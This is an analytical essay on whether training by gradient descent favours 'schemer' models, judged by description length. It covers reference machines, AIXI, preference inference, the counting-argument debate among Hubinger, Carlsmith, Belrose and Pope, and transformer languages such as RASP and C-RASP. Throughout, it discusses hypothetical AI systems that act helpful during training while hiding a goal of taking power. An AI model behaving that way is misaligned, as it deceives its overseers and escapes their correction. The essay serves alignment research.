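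Choosing the smallest machine raises a similar problem, because a machine's size depends on the notation. Tromp's universal machine takes 232 bits in binary lambda calculus, and an earlier one of his takes 425 bits in combinatory logic. Each figure is a machine's length in its own language, so the two figures don't establish which machine is smaller. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues put the constants between languages at 10,000 to 100,000 bits, by rough analogy with early home computers, where interpreters for languages like Pascal could fit into a few kilobytes. Carlsmith, by comparison, estimates that two goals differ by at most fifty bits. Bauwens and colleagues also suggest, not very seriously, that a large language model could serve as the standard, since it assigns a probability to any text. People would then have to agree on a model and its training data.

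Some evidence suggests that ordinary machines agree more closely than these bounds require. In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) estimated the complexity of very short strings without choosing a single universal machine. They considered all of the roughly 27 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols, used symmetries to avoid running most of them, and stopped each run after 500 steps. They counted how often each string was output. By the coding theorem, a string's complexity is close to the negative logarithm of its probability, so a string that many machines output counts as simple. This gave them values for every string of up to 11 bits and most strings of 12 to 16 bits.

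They report that these estimates are consistent with earlier ones from machines with at most four states. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that languages with different basic operations would also agree, because both sets of machines follow the same design. The coding theorem also has its own constant, which could be large compared with the length of a 16-bit string. Ordinary languages probably agree on extreme cases, such as whether a million zeros are simpler than the results of a million coin tosses. It is much less clear whether they would agree on which of two goals is simpler when the goals differ by a few dozen bits.

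### A bad machine can ruin an ideal agent

The choice of machine matters even more for an agent that acts on its predictions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by a simplicity prior, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers have treated it as a mathematical ideal of intelligence.

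Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky or malicious choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, such as doing nothing. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but sends it to "hell", where it never gets any reward again, if it deviates. On a suitable machine, this environment gets about 99% of the weight, and the normal possibilities share the remaining 1%. The agent can then expect at most about 1% of the maximum reward from deviating, so it follows the policy if it expects more than that from doing so.

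Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because while the agent obeys, the environment with the threat of hell and the normal mixture of environments give every observation the same probability. By Bayes's rule, the odds between them then stay the same. Training data can leave the odds of a schemer unchanged in the same way. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the imposed policy gets every third bit right, so AIXI scores one third, while random guessing would score one half.

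Requiring short translators doesn't reliably exclude these machines. With the 99% weighting above, the bad machine needs only seven extra bits to run programs written for the good one. For the good machine to run the bad one's programs, the translator has to be roughly as long as an interpreter plus the chosen policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. Leike and Hutter say that such machines should count as unnatural, but a limit on translator length that is loose enough to admit several ordinary languages might well admit this machine too.

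The same construction undermines a well-known measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg. The measure scores an agent by its average reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. An AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. There is also a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

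The choice of machine matters less for prediction than for action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a change of machine adds at most a constant number of errors when the task is to predict a fixed computable sequence, but that no such theorem can hold for the agent AIXI. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent never sees the results of actions it didn't take. Deliberate exploration therefore helps an agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. However, Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent has to take actions that it knows are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

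### Grue and simplicity realism

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for everyday language in the 1950s. He called a thing grue if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

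The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but this makes it more complicated than "green" only for people who start with the words "green" and "blue". Suppose other people grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to blue things examined before the date and green things not examined before it. They would define a green thing as one that is grue and examined before the date, or bleen and not examined before it. Their definition of "green" also mentions the date, and it is as long as our definition of "grue". The machines U and V, with their swapped goals, are related in the same way.

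On Hubinger's account, a schemer's weights don't need to store the switch from being helpful to taking power, because the schemer works it out while running. If that is right, we can't dismiss schemers on similar grounds just because "be helpful until you can take power, then take it" sounds longer than "be helpful".

One common response to the dependence on language is to rely on evidence to outweigh the choice of language, but training data can't do this if schemers behave just like the intended model. Another is to treat the language as a subjective choice, like any other prior. This is consistent, but the outcome of gradient descent doesn't depend on anyone's prior, so this approach can't predict what training will produce unless training itself determines the language.

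The third response is that some languages are objectively better than others. Carlsmith calls one such view "simplicity realism", which holds that simplicity is an objective matter on which most sufficiently intelligent beings could agree. He doubts it because it risks mistaking a fact about how evolved human brains process information for something deeper. It can also become circular. If a machine counts as simple because another machine can emulate it with a short program, we have to ask whether the other machine is simple, and so on. But he allows that simplicity might turn up in enough places to justify realism in the end.

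Even if realism were right and one language were objectively the simplest, gradient descent might favour goals that are short in some other language. Someone who predicts schemers from an objective measure of simplicity would therefore also have to show that training follows that measure.

### Can simplicity reveal what someone wants?

Even if we agreed on a reasonable language, we might still be unable to identify a goal from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out her preferences. They describe the person by a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which includes all her biases and turns R into her behaviour, the policy p(R). Many pairs of planner and reward function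 give the same policy.

Suppose, for example, that a woman says she wants to be healthy but keeps smoking. Here are four accounts that fit everything she does:

| Account | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Mostly to be healthy | Fairly sensibly, but with weak self-control |
| Greedy | To do whatever she in fact does at each moment | Perfectly, by taking the action with the highest immediate reward |
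| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores her wants |
| Reversed | The opposite of what the reasonable account says | As the reasonable planner would if her wants were the opposite |

Armstrong and Mindermann call accounts like the greedy and indifferent ones degenerate, and prove that they are close to the shortest possible. Take the shortest pair that fits the woman's behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward gives her policy. A short piece of code then turns the policy into the greedy account, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to all others. If these steps add at most c bits, then

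K(greedy account) ≤ K(shortest account) + c

The same reasoning applies to the indifferent account. The reversed account negates both the planner and the reward, which leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the reasonable account, so the lengths of these two also differ by at most c bits. An observer who relied on simplicity alone could choose the reversed account and try to make the woman ill.

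The proof applies to any language in which the steps have short descriptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c seems low enough. They admit that the theorem is false in some languages, such as one in which the reasonable account is written as the single symbol 0 and all other accounts are extremely long.

They also argue, without proof, that the reasonable account is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person's view changes over time, so any one account seems to contain many choices that the behaviour alone doesn't settle.

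Daniel Kokotajlo has replied that Occam's razor may be sufficient after all. The weak point is the unproved claim about length. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may well contain something like a planner and a reward, since brains plausibly produce behaviour in roughly that way. If so, the reasonable account is close to the shortest too. Similarly, in physics, a "law" that lists every event needs no initial conditions, and by a similar proof it is nearly as short as the shortest combination of laws and initial conditions. Physicists still use simplicity to find laws, apparently with success.

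This reply weakens the case that simplicity favours degenerate accounts, but it may leave several accounts within c bits of one another, and even small differences between them could matter under the simplicity prior. In most familiar languages, the reasonable account should be slightly shorter than the reversed one because it doesn't need the minus signs. But each account is the reverse of the other, so in a language whose basic planning operation minimises a score instead of maximising it, the reasonable account might be the one that needs them.

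Hubinger's three-part picture of a trained model has the same ambiguity if we know only how the model behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, but researchers can also inspect a network's weights. They could in principle find out which operations the network actually uses and measure the length of its goal in terms of those operations.

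## Which language matters for a network trained by gradient descent?

The language that matters is the one in which description length best predicts what training produces. Among networks that fit the training data equally well, the ones that gradient descent reaches most often have short descriptions in this language. If gradient descent is biased towards certain operations or concepts, a language with the same bias will give better predictions than a neutral one.

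Some languages clearly fail this test. One such language can describe a function only by listing its output for every possible input. For adding two numbers of up to four digits, there are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so every list takes about 179 megabytes (*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope, 2024). Correct addition is therefore exactly as long as a rule that gives the right sums for 992 training problems and random answers to everything else. If these lengths determined what gradient descent finds, a network trained on those 992 problems should fail on nearly all new ones, because the random rules vastly outnumber correct addition. In practice such networks do generalise, so the lengths of these lists are no guide to what gradient descent finds.

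### Four candidate measures

The first candidate is Hubinger's code length, though in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he also discusses the difficulty of specifying an algorithm in the weights. Carlsmith separates the two ideas and uses "re-writing simplicity" for the length of the algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. He notes that this measure assumes the network carries out something more abstract than its list of weights. If it doesn't, the shortest faithful program may be little more than a copy of the network. Gradient descent doesn't operate on Python code, so code length can predict its results only if it correlates with some property of the weights.

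Carlsmith's own count of the weights a network uses for an algorithm, which he calls parameter simplicity, needs no rewriting. But he doesn't say how to count them. One could count only the weights that would change the behaviour if altered, but many weights in a real network affect a behaviour slightly, so one would have to decide how large an effect matters.

A third measure is the probability of a function at random initialisation. Some share of all the possible random draws of the starting weights would already compute a given function f. If P(f) is that share, the length of f is

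L(f) = −log2 P(f)

so a function that one draw in 1,024 computes is ten bits long. This measure would matter a great deal if gradient descent worked like repeated random drawing in which one keeps only the networks that fit the data. The odds between two functions f and g that both fit would then be

P(f) / P(g) = 2^(L(g) − L(f))

which is the simplicity prior at full strength. Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues in which the two processes gave fairly similar probabilities.

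The last candidate is how much one must add to a pretrained model to give it a goal. This is a conditional length, like K(g | w), but measured in the changes that fine-tuning makes easily.

These last two measures are more closely related than they look. If w is the world model and g the goal, the ordinary rules of probability give

−log2 P(w and g) = −log2 P(w) − log2 P(g | w)

Two models with the same world model share the first term on the right, so only the second term can differ between their goals. Initial probability and added length would therefore rank goals in the same order if fine-tuning worked like a random draw from all the networks that contain w. Fine-tuning may not work like such a draw, because it starts from one particular network and may end close to it.

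The evidence is mixed on how much the starting point and route of training matter. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* mentions a study in which the language model BERT was fine-tuned many times on the same data. Some of the resulting models generalised in almost exactly the same way and others completely differently. Hubinger also cites "grokking", in which a network performs poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm, as evidence that the starting point and route matter less. If goals vary between training runs as the BERT models did, no measure of the finished goal, in any language, can fully predict which goal training will produce.

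### One goal in four languages

Suppose that during fine-tuning a computer stores each reward as a number in a particular memory cell. Consider the goal of making that number as large as possible.

| Measure | How long is the goal? |
|---|---|
| Python code | One line, if the program can read the memory cell |
| Weights used | Much longer, because the network receives text and needs weights that represent the computer, the cell and what affects it |
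| Probability at random initialisation | Extremely long, because hardly any random network represents computers at all |
| Addition to a pretrained model | Short if the model already has a concept of the stored reward, longer if training has to assemble one |

The goal of doing what the user means would take an enormous Python program to specify, but perhaps only a small addition to a model that has learned from human conversation. It would then be longer than the memory-cell goal in Python but shorter for the pretrained model. At random initialisation, both goals are so improbable that nobody could estimate the difference between their probabilities by sampling networks.

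Hubinger discusses almost this case in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. When a listener asks whether a model could easily point to the reward signal, Hubinger answers that "the reward signal" could mean the result of a mathematical function or the values in certain transistors, and that it is usually complex to specify in terms of the model's environment. He says the simplest target will presumably concern things "directly in the model's ontology" (the concepts it uses to represent the world), and so is more likely to be about humans.

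This is a judgement about what is short for a trained model, even though Hubinger defines simplicity by the length of code. It seems sensible, but he is right to say "presumably", since he offers no measurement. A model that has read thousands of papers on reinforcement learning may have a good concept of its reward. The remark also doesn't favour the intended goal over a schemer's, because gold coins are in the model's ontology too.

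### Does "short" only mean "likely"?

One objection to choosing the language by its predictions is that it makes the argument circular. Someone could define the length of a goal as minus the logarithm of the probability that training produces it. Short goals would then be likely by definition, and the claim that "training favours schemers because their goals are short" would not explain why training favours schemers.

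Belrose and Pope say that one reasonable definition of "simple" is "short in an efficient language", meaning one that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses. On this definition "simplicity is simply another word for likelihood", so an intuition that gold coins are a simpler goal than honesty is no reason to expect a model to have the gold-coin goal.

Carlsmith calls this kind of simplicity trivial. Suppose a town has a thousand inhabitants, half of them men, and each is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" is one bit long in the trivial sense, because it has a probability of one half. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is longer because fewer people fit it. A detective who knows the probabilities learns nothing more from the lengths. Occam's razor, by contrast, is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent measure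 are more likely to be true.

Carlsmith suspects that some people who call schemers' goals simple mean only that training can reach some goal in that set with little work. He compares this to a box of gas, where it takes less work to spread the molecules roughly evenly than to get them all into one corner. Using "simple" this way restates the counting argument, and it can mislead people into thinking that any particular schemer's goal is simple. Hubinger comes close to this usage in his talk when he explains simplicity as how carefully one has to aim to hit a class of models.

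The objection applies to anyone who sets the lengths by looking at the result, but researchers can still choose a measure because it has predicted well in the past. Trusting a weather model because its past forecasts were good isn't circular, as long as it makes each new forecast in advance. Similarly, researchers could fix a measure of length, test it on training runs where they can identify what the network learned, and only then apply it to goals.

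The network sorts figures by colour, though sorting by shape would have worked equally well. Saying afterwards that colour must have been simpler doesn't explain this. Someone who had written a short program for each rule beforehand might have found that averaging pixel colours takes less code than recognising an outline. They could then have predicted that the network would sort by colour, and the result could have proved them wrong.

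By this standard, code length, the number of weights and probability at initialisation can each give the simplicity argument some content. The last qualifies, even though it is itself a probability, because one can estimate it without running gradient descent. The claim that gradient descent tends to find the functions that are more probable at initialisation may be false.

### What the Levin bound adds

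A theorem sometimes called the Levin bound seems to supply the missing link between simplicity and probability. In Carlsmith's summary, the chance that random weights compute a function f is at most

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where the constant c depends on the network's parameter space but not on f. Complex functions must therefore be rare among random networks.

One can derive the bound by turning the network into a language. Suppose a program of d bits describes the architecture and the way the weights are drawn. With this program, a machine can work out how likely each function is and assign short codewords to the likely ones, for example with a Huffman code, a standard method from data compression. A function of probability P(f) gets a codeword of about −log2 P(f) bits, so that

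K(f) ≤ −log2 P(f) + d + a small constant

Rearranging this gives the bound, with d as part of c.

Carlsmith finds the result fairly vacuous on this reading. The same derivation works for any distribution over weights, because the distribution itself provides a code in which likely functions have short descriptions. The bound limits how common complex functions can be but doesn't require simple ones to be common, so even a distribution with no bias satisfies it. Suppose all the possible lists of sums were equally likely, each with a probability of about 2^(−1.43 billion). No list has a complexity much above 1.43 billion bits, so the bound holds, even though correct addition is no more likely than any other list.

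The theorem has some content, because K is fixed by a machine that has nothing to do with the network. If d is small, a function that is very complex on that machine can't be common among random networks. Carlsmith reports that Mingard considers the theorem non-trivial, but Carlsmith says he doesn't yet understand how it is. Either way, the theorem gives little help with goals, because an upper limit on each of two probabilities doesn't determine which is larger.

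Carlsmith is more impressed by experiments that measure simplicity independently, as the argument requires, using methods related to file compression. These experiments find that simple functions do come up more often in random networks. But he gives a reason for caution about extending this result to goals. Gradient descent may favour simple functions partly because real-world patterns are simple, so a bias towards simplicity improves predictions. Goals aren't predictions, and unless there are moral facts for a model to discover, there is no true goal that a simple one would be more likely to match.

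### Do calculations about programs apply to networks?

Belrose and Hubinger disagree about whether reasoning with universal machines has any bearing on neural networks. The dispute began with Belrose and Pope's parody of the simplicity argument. They point out that a network that memorises its training data can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as giving the same output every time, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated there. By the logic of the simplicity argument, training should favour memorisation. Since it usually doesn't, they reject the form of the argument. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to an unrelated function doesn't look simple to him.

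The essay makes a parallel argument against counting, using the addition example, where rules that memorise vastly outnumber rules that generalise but networks generalise anyway. Hubinger replied in a comment that one has to count infinite strings of bits, as in the coin-flip justification of the simplicity prior. A program of n bits then has weight 2^(−n), whatever bits come after it.

To put numbers on his example, suppose that a general rule takes 100 bits, while a program that memorises the data takes 200 bits plus another 1,000 to specify what it does on unseen inputs. There are 2^1000 such memorising programs, but each is 1,200 bits long, so their combined weight is 2^(−200). The single general rule has a weight of 2^(−100), which is 2^100 times the weight of all the memorising programs together.

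The same method can favor schemers even when each schemer's goal takes more bits to describe than the intended goal. Suppose the intended goal takes 40 bits and the shortest schemer's goal takes 50, of which 30 make it a long-term goal and 20 specify what it is about. If every setting of those 20 bits gives some long-term goal, all schemers together have a weight of 2^(−30), against 2^(−40) for the intended goal, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 for a schemer. Hubinger makes the argument with letters instead of numbers, and adds that he thinks the intended goal is probably longer than the shortest schemer's anyway.

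The calculation is sound, and it shows that one way of counting can fail without discrediting all the others. But it assumes that "any long-term goal" takes fewer bits than the intended goal. In a language where goals are short-term by default and making one long-term takes 60 bits, the same calculation gives odds of a million to one in favour of the intended goal. Hubinger acknowledges the question of which universal machine to use.

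Belrose rejects the whole approach. She argues that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. She prefers theories made for networks, such as the neural network Gaussian process, which describes the functions that very wide networks compute with random weights. She also thinks that people who predict schemers give too little attention to research on how real networks generalise.

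She took Hubinger to be offering Kolmogorov complexity as "the proper formalism" for neural networks. He replied that he had used it because it is easy to reason about, and that he considers it right about some important features of how networks generalise and badly wrong about others. He objected that the essay's counting followed no consistent formalism. He compared a formalism to a proof checker, which can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true. He said he would welcome a counting argument based on the Gaussian process, though he finds it hard to connect such low-level mathematics with something like deception.

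Belrose is right that a result about random programs isn't evidence about gradient descent until someone connects the two. But description length still applies to a circuit of fixed size, though in a different language. Far more settings of the weights may compute one function than another, and the logarithm of that ratio is a length in bits. Hubinger's defence also leaves the main assumption unsupported, because we can't infer from a proof checker that long-term goals take few bits to specify in a network.

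### What does an extra step of reasoning cost?

Pope proposes counting weight settings instead. Every computation a network performs needs some weights to have suitable values, so each additional step reduces the number of settings that qualify. He imagines an image generator that draws a llama in its early layers, deletes it, and then draws the picture the user asked for. Networks whose early layers do nothing in particular far outnumber those whose early layers draw any llama at all. Naively counting the many possible llamas would wrongly suggest that most image generators contain one.

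Pope thinks a schemer's goal is like the llama. The schemer has to hold a goal, infer that doing well in training will serve it, work out what doing well requires, and do it. Other models need only the last two steps. He therefore thinks schemers do worse than other models on Carlsmith's own preferred measure, the number of weights. If, for illustration, the extra steps required 200 weights to be positive, and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, specifying those signs would take 200 bits. That is four times the most that Carlsmith thinks a schemer could save by having a goal that is easy to point to.

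Pope also expects long chains of reasoning to be rarer than short ones that run in parallel. In a network of twelve layers, a chain of six steps, each in a later layer than the one before, can be placed in 924 ways. Two chains of three steps each can be placed in 220 × 220 = 48,400 ways, because each can be placed independently of the other. The parallel arrangement is about 52 times more common, an advantage of nearly six bits. If scheming takes a longer chain than honest work does, this should count against scheming as well.

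Hubinger replies that Pope's comparison understates what the other models have to do. Every model needs some way of working out how to do well in training, which is hard. A model that pursues reward may have to store a detailed specification of what training rewards, which he thinks a schemer doesn't need. He agrees that reasoning at run time uses weights, but says that storing the conclusions would not always use fewer, which is why networks don't memorise all their training data. Pope answers that the schemer's additional steps still need their own circuits, whatever motivates them.

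Carlsmith regards Pope's argument as a version of the speed argument, which says that training penalises a schemer's extra reasoning. In his reply to the essay, he says he gives this extra reasoning more weight than the schemer's freedom to have a simpler goal. He also thinks direct evidence about the biases of gradient descent would quickly outweigh any counting argument, and he encourages Belrose and Pope to develop their evidence.

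Much of the disagreement is about whether a schemer can reuse machinery that other models need too. In Python, a program that already has a planning function can call it again with one short line, so scheming adds almost no code. A transformer can't jump back to an earlier layer while it computes a single token. If it has to plan once to choose a strategy and again to carry it out, it may need more weights for a second copy of the planner in later layers. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the same weights run again for every new token, so it may not need the second copy. The extra complexity Pope describes is therefore probably highest for models that answer immediately, and lower for models that reason at length in text, which developers can at least read.

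## What is short for a transformer before it has learned anything?

A computation is short for an untrained transformer if it needs few of the operations that attention and feed-forward networks provide. Counting tokens, comparing them and looking one up are all short. Repeating a step once for every token is long, although Python can do it in a single line. Researchers have built small programming languages from a transformer's operations, and program length in these languages predicts fairly well what transformers learn about strings of symbols. But training doesn't always find a short program, even when one exists. In one experiment, training produced a solution more than 3,000 times longer than the best one known.

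### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program turns a sequence into another sequence of the same length. Some of its operations change each item separately, for example by adding 1 to every number, and these correspond to a transformer's feed-forward networks. Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together correspond to attention. For each position, `select` compares it with all positions and marks those that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions.

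For example, this program counts how often each letter of a word occurs:

`selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))`

For "hello", `select` matches each letter with itself and the two l's with each other, so the output is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. The Python version, `[x.count(c) for c in x]`, is about as long.

The languages diverge on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

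| Language | Program for parity |
|---|---|
| Python | `sum(x) % 2` |
| RASP | `selector_width(select(tokens, 1, ==)) % 2` |
| RASP-L | None known |

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduces RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. RASP allows any operation on a single item, such as finding the remainder when a number of any size is divided by 2. A feed-forward network would have to learn that operation from examples, and what it learns from numbers up to 20 might not work for 40. RASP-L therefore allows only integers that fit in eight bits. A program can compare two positions or step to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

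Neither version has loops that run for as long as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each line of RASP-L compiles into at most one layer, so the number of lines in a program is roughly an upper limit on the number of layers it needs. It may need fewer, because one layer can sometimes do the work of several lines.

### Does program length predict what transformers learn?

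Training a network on short inputs and testing it on longer ones can show which rule it has learned, because many rules fit the short inputs equally well but give different outputs on the longer ones.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to pass this test if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution has a simple RASP-L program, and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs. They also propose a stronger "toy model", in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. This is close to prediction with a simplicity prior whose reference machine is made for transformers.

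Small transformers trained from scratch generalised to longer inputs on four of seven tasks. These four had simple RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Networks that had learned to count on sequences of 60 or more tokens were nearly perfect up to 150. The networks did not generalise on addition, parity, or copying a string with repeated symbols. On addition and parity, accuracy fell to chance when the input was only five tokens longer than in training.

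This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to leave out operations that are hard to learn. Their experiments that tried to change the outcome are more convincing, and they also help answer the objection that "short" might only mean "likely". In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last digits. If the network writes the answer backwards, each carry depends only on what it has just written, and the RASP-L program becomes much shorter. With this change, and with labels on the digits to help the networks match positions, most networks trained on more than 40 digits solved 50-digit problems perfectly, even those with the longest possible carries. Networks that wrote the digits in the usual order failed on such problems until the training data included far more long carries.

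Parity also became learnable when the network could write down a running answer, odd or even, after each 1. But on the task of finding the most frequent symbol, training slowed and accuracy fell when the network wrote down intermediate steps that seem natural to people but have no short RASP-L program.

A further experiment compared two measures of simplicity. The task was to say whether 20 bits were all 1. During training, zeros appeared only among the first 15 bits, so a rule that ignored the last five would have fitted just as well. The simplest fitting rule ignores them if simplicity is measured by polynomial degree. If it is measured by program length in RASP-L, the simplest rule is one line that searches the whole input for a zero, because ignoring five positions would take extra code. The trained transformer detected zeros among the last five bits every time. Zhou and colleagues add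 that plain feed-forward networks don't behave this way.

The result supports RASP-L over polynomials, but it doesn't distinguish RASP-L from Python, because `all(x)` is also shorter than `all(x[:15])` in Python. Parity does distinguish them, since it is one of the shortest programs in Python but one of the hardest tasks for a transformer.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task with a short RASP program may not be easy to learn. A small transformer might find the program by chance, but a large one with random weights probably mixes many computations chaotically until it finds one worth strengthening. The RASP conjecture concerns networks that have already learned their training data, so it allows for tasks that have short programs but are hard to learn.

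Which programs are short also depends on the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on longer inputs when a network applies the same layers repeatedly, with more rounds for longer problems. Parity, copying and addition all have short RASP-L programs if the program can be run repeatedly in this way. A schemer's extra planning may require a second copy of the planner in an ordinary transformer, but would presumably add less description length in a looped one.

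### From a conjecture to a theorem

RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with an extended form of C-RASP, a counting language from earlier work by Yang and Chiang. Each line of a C-RASP program gives every position either a yes-or-no value or a count. Lines can count the earlier positions where a condition holds, add or subtract counts, compare them, and choose between two counts depending on a condition.

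For example, a program can detect whether "ab" occurs in a string by marking every b that directly follows an a, counting the marks, and checking that the count is at least 1. This program uses the extended form, which also lets programs look at nearby positions and use patterns that repeat at regular intervals.

Huang and colleagues then prove a result about an idealised learner. For each n, the learner considers transformers that accept inputs of up to n tokens. It keeps those that give the right answers on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one that comes close to minimising a penalty R. The penalty rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the precision of the numbers and the size of the weights. It is also higher when attention depends on the distance between far-apart positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every large enough n the chosen transformer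 is right on all inputs of up to n tokens.

The proof works because the penalty R stays bounded as n grows, and only finitely many algorithms have a penalty below a given bound. Longer training inputs eventually rule out every wrong algorithm among them. R plays the same role as description length, since only finitely many programs are shorter than a given length. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't explicitly minimise R and that real training never covers all short inputs.

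They also prove that some tasks have no C-RASP program, including parity, adding numbers of any length and copying arbitrary strings. For copying, consider a string of two million bits. Checking whether its second half matches its first requires all one million bits of the first half. But in the transformers that the theorem covers, everything computed on the second half can be computed from a summary of the first half whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the summary is about 20 bits times a constant that depends on the network, which is far too short to hold the first half when the string is long enough.

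In experiments, they trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The tests included 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow some rule. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. In previous work, LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, did well on all 17. An LSTM can easily keep a running parity bit in its memory, so parity is short for an LSTM but long for a transformer.

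Later tests gave similar results. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell steadily with length for the others. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains why a preference for simple solutions would lead to such failures. A transformer can often represent a task outside C-RASP up to some fixed length, but longer inputs require a larger model or larger weights, so no single compact solution works for all lengths.

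C-RASP has since become the standard language for this work, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026), though the guarantees still assume an idealised learner. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove that deeper C-RASP programs can do things that shallower ones can't, and that the same holds for a class of transformers with limited precision. Their experiments suggest that the theory predicts how many layers a transformer needs to generalise on certain tasks.

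The theorem doesn't specify how large N is, so it can't be used to determine how long the training inputs must be. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found computable limits for C-RASP programs with one layer and for some with two. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that C-RASP as a whole has no computable limit, because the required length grows faster than any computable function. A restricted form of C-RASP, equivalent in power to fixed-precision transformers, has an exponential limit.

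For this restricted form and one other, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the number of training examples that guarantees generalisation grows exponentially with the size of the smallest program for the task. If that number doubled with each extra symbol in the program, ten more symbols would multiply it by 1,024. This gives program length a concrete meaning for at least an idealised transformer, because ruling out the rivals of a longer rule takes far more data. However, training data can't rule out a schemer that behaves exactly like the intended model, so these bounds don't apply to comparing the two.

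### A transformer as the reference machine

RASP-L and C-RASP are deliberately weak languages, but a transformer can also serve as a universal reference machine if it is allowed to grow. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* by building weights that make a transformer imitate a universal Turing machine.

Their construction puts a block of extra tokens in front of the input, one for each cell on the machine's tapes. The program occupies the first of these cells, and each of its bits is stored in the network as a weight of 1 or −1, not supplied in a user's prompt. The remaining weights act as an interpreter. Each layer performs one step of the machine. Attention reads the symbols under the machine's heads, and the feed-forward network looks up the next action, changes the symbols and moves the heads. All layers share the same weights,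 so a longer run needs more layers but no new weights. A longer program needs only more extra tokens.

The length of a function is then the number of bits in the shortest program that makes this transformer compute it. Shaw and colleagues turn this into something a network could be trained to minimise. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a list of inputs X, and that Alice wants to send Bob the correct outputs Y. She first sends a model h and then whatever corrections Bob needs to get from the model's predictions to the outputs:

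total length = −log2 α(h) − log2 p(Y | X; h)

Here α(h) is the prior probability of the model's weights, and p is the probability the model assigns to the correct outputs. A more complicated model takes more bits to send but may need fewer bits for corrections.

The prior α determines what counts as a simple model, and most choices miss some regularities. Shaw and colleagues call a family of such codes asymptotically optimal if, as the limits on the machine's time and memory grow, the shortest total length is at most

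min over f of [K(f) − log2 p(Y | X; f)] + c

where f ranges over all computable models and c doesn't depend on the data. No other code of this two-part kind can beat such a family by more than a constant, whatever pattern the data contain. In the proof, a network that stores a program of length m gets a prior probability of 2^(−m), and any network that isn't built around the interpreter gets zero.

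The constant remains because the prior still favours one Turing machine. The interpreter adds no bits to the description length in this construction, but only because the prior rules out all networks without it. A prior built around a different machine would give lengths that differ by at most the translation constant between the two machines. That difference hardly matters for a large dataset, as for *War and Peace*.

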